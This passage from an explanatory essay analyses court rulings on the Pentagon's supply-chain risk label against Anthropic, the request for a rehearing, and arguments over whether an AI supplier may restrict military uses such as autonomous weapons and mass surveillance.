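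The measures in the California case are also harder to explain as a reaction to a contract dispute. A disagreement about weapons and surveillance might justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it doesn't explain why an arts agency should stop using Claude for its website. A judge reviewing all the measures therefore had more reason to suspect punishment than judges reviewing only the exclusion from defence work.

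The courts also differed in how far they trusted the government. The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security, while Lin described an "empty invocation of national security". Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should not defer when the stated security reason is a pretext. That principle seems right, but judges must first decide whether the reason is a pretext, which was the point in dispute.

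The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. The 2018 law normally requires the government to warn a supplier and let it respond first, but allows a delay for an urgent national security need. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Hegseth had announced his decision on social media before Anthropic had this chance to respond.

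### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full appeals court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions by the Supreme Court and the appeals court.

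By 20 November, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it probably would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed smaller panels that sided with the government. Three cases are a limited basis for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready alternative.

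Until a court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for defence work. Contractors can still use it for unrelated business. The government may challenge the California ruling. It had already appealed against the March injunction, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court.

### The case for leaving lawful use to the government

Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president. The appeals court majority in Washington wrote that in a republic the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks of military technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same point more bluntly, writing in a post quoted by Fox News that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei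 also accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

The argument is easier to see with a supplier whose limits are less appealing. Suppose an AI company relied on investors with business in China, and its contract barred the Pentagon from using its model to defend Taiwan. The company might be completely open about this and have no hostile intent. Most people who sympathise with Anthropic would still want the Pentagon to keep that model out of its planning systems, including any that contractors built. The majority's definition covers such a company, but Henderson's might not.

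Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects when a company becomes part of the military's systems and then wants a say in how the military uses them.

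This complaint has some force, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had added the limits after the Pentagon bought Claude. Amodei says the two uses were never part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. By his account, the Pentagon accepted the limits when it bought Claude and later wanted different terms.

The Pentagon is only one part of the elected government, alongside Congress and the courts, and a clause allowing any lawful use leaves most day-to-day legal questions to the Pentagon's own lawyers. Amodei says the purchase of Americans' data has met opposition from both parties in Congress. Mass surveillance could also make it harder for citizens to organise against the officials they elected, so a limit on it is hard to dismiss as undemocratic, even though no one voted for the limit.

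### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is much like an engine maker's refusal to certify an aircraft engine for temperatures at which it tends to fail. The air force may find the refusal inconvenient, but the manufacturer probably knows the engine best. Anthropic likewise knows more than the Pentagon about where Claude makes mistakes, and it would be strange to punish a supplier for saying that its product isn't good enough.

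The limit on surveillance is different, because Anthropic has no special expertise in what democracy requires. To justify this limit, it has to rely on the ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. Customers who dislike the choice can buy from someone else, and by May at least eight companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. The Pentagon could also specify in its contracts which AI tools its contractors may use.

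The government therefore seems right that it doesn't have to buy a model with limits it dislikes, but wrong to call those limits a form of sabotage. Besides ending a purchase, the label shows every customer that the government considers the company a danger, and it can cost the company far more than the contract was worth.

The consequences for Anthropic affect what other suppliers will dare to ask for. Henderson wrote that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat". Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed or joined briefs on Anthropic's side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. Their support doesn't settle the legal question, but it shows that many people who had run the armed forces did not think the military needed this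 power.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's punishment has already deterred other companies from insisting on limits. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of it, and Google gave up its veto two months later. But both wanted the business, and Google had dropped its exclusion of weapons a year before anyone threatened Anthropic. A company that wanted to insist on a limit but gave it up out of fear would be stronger evidence, but it would have little reason to admit this.

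If the ruling stands, it could also affect safeguards that the Pentagon has accepted. OpenAI's engineers may one day find that a classifier is blocking a use the Pentagon considers lawful. They would have to decide whether to keep the classifier running, knowing that a court had allowed the government to exclude a company for this kind of control.
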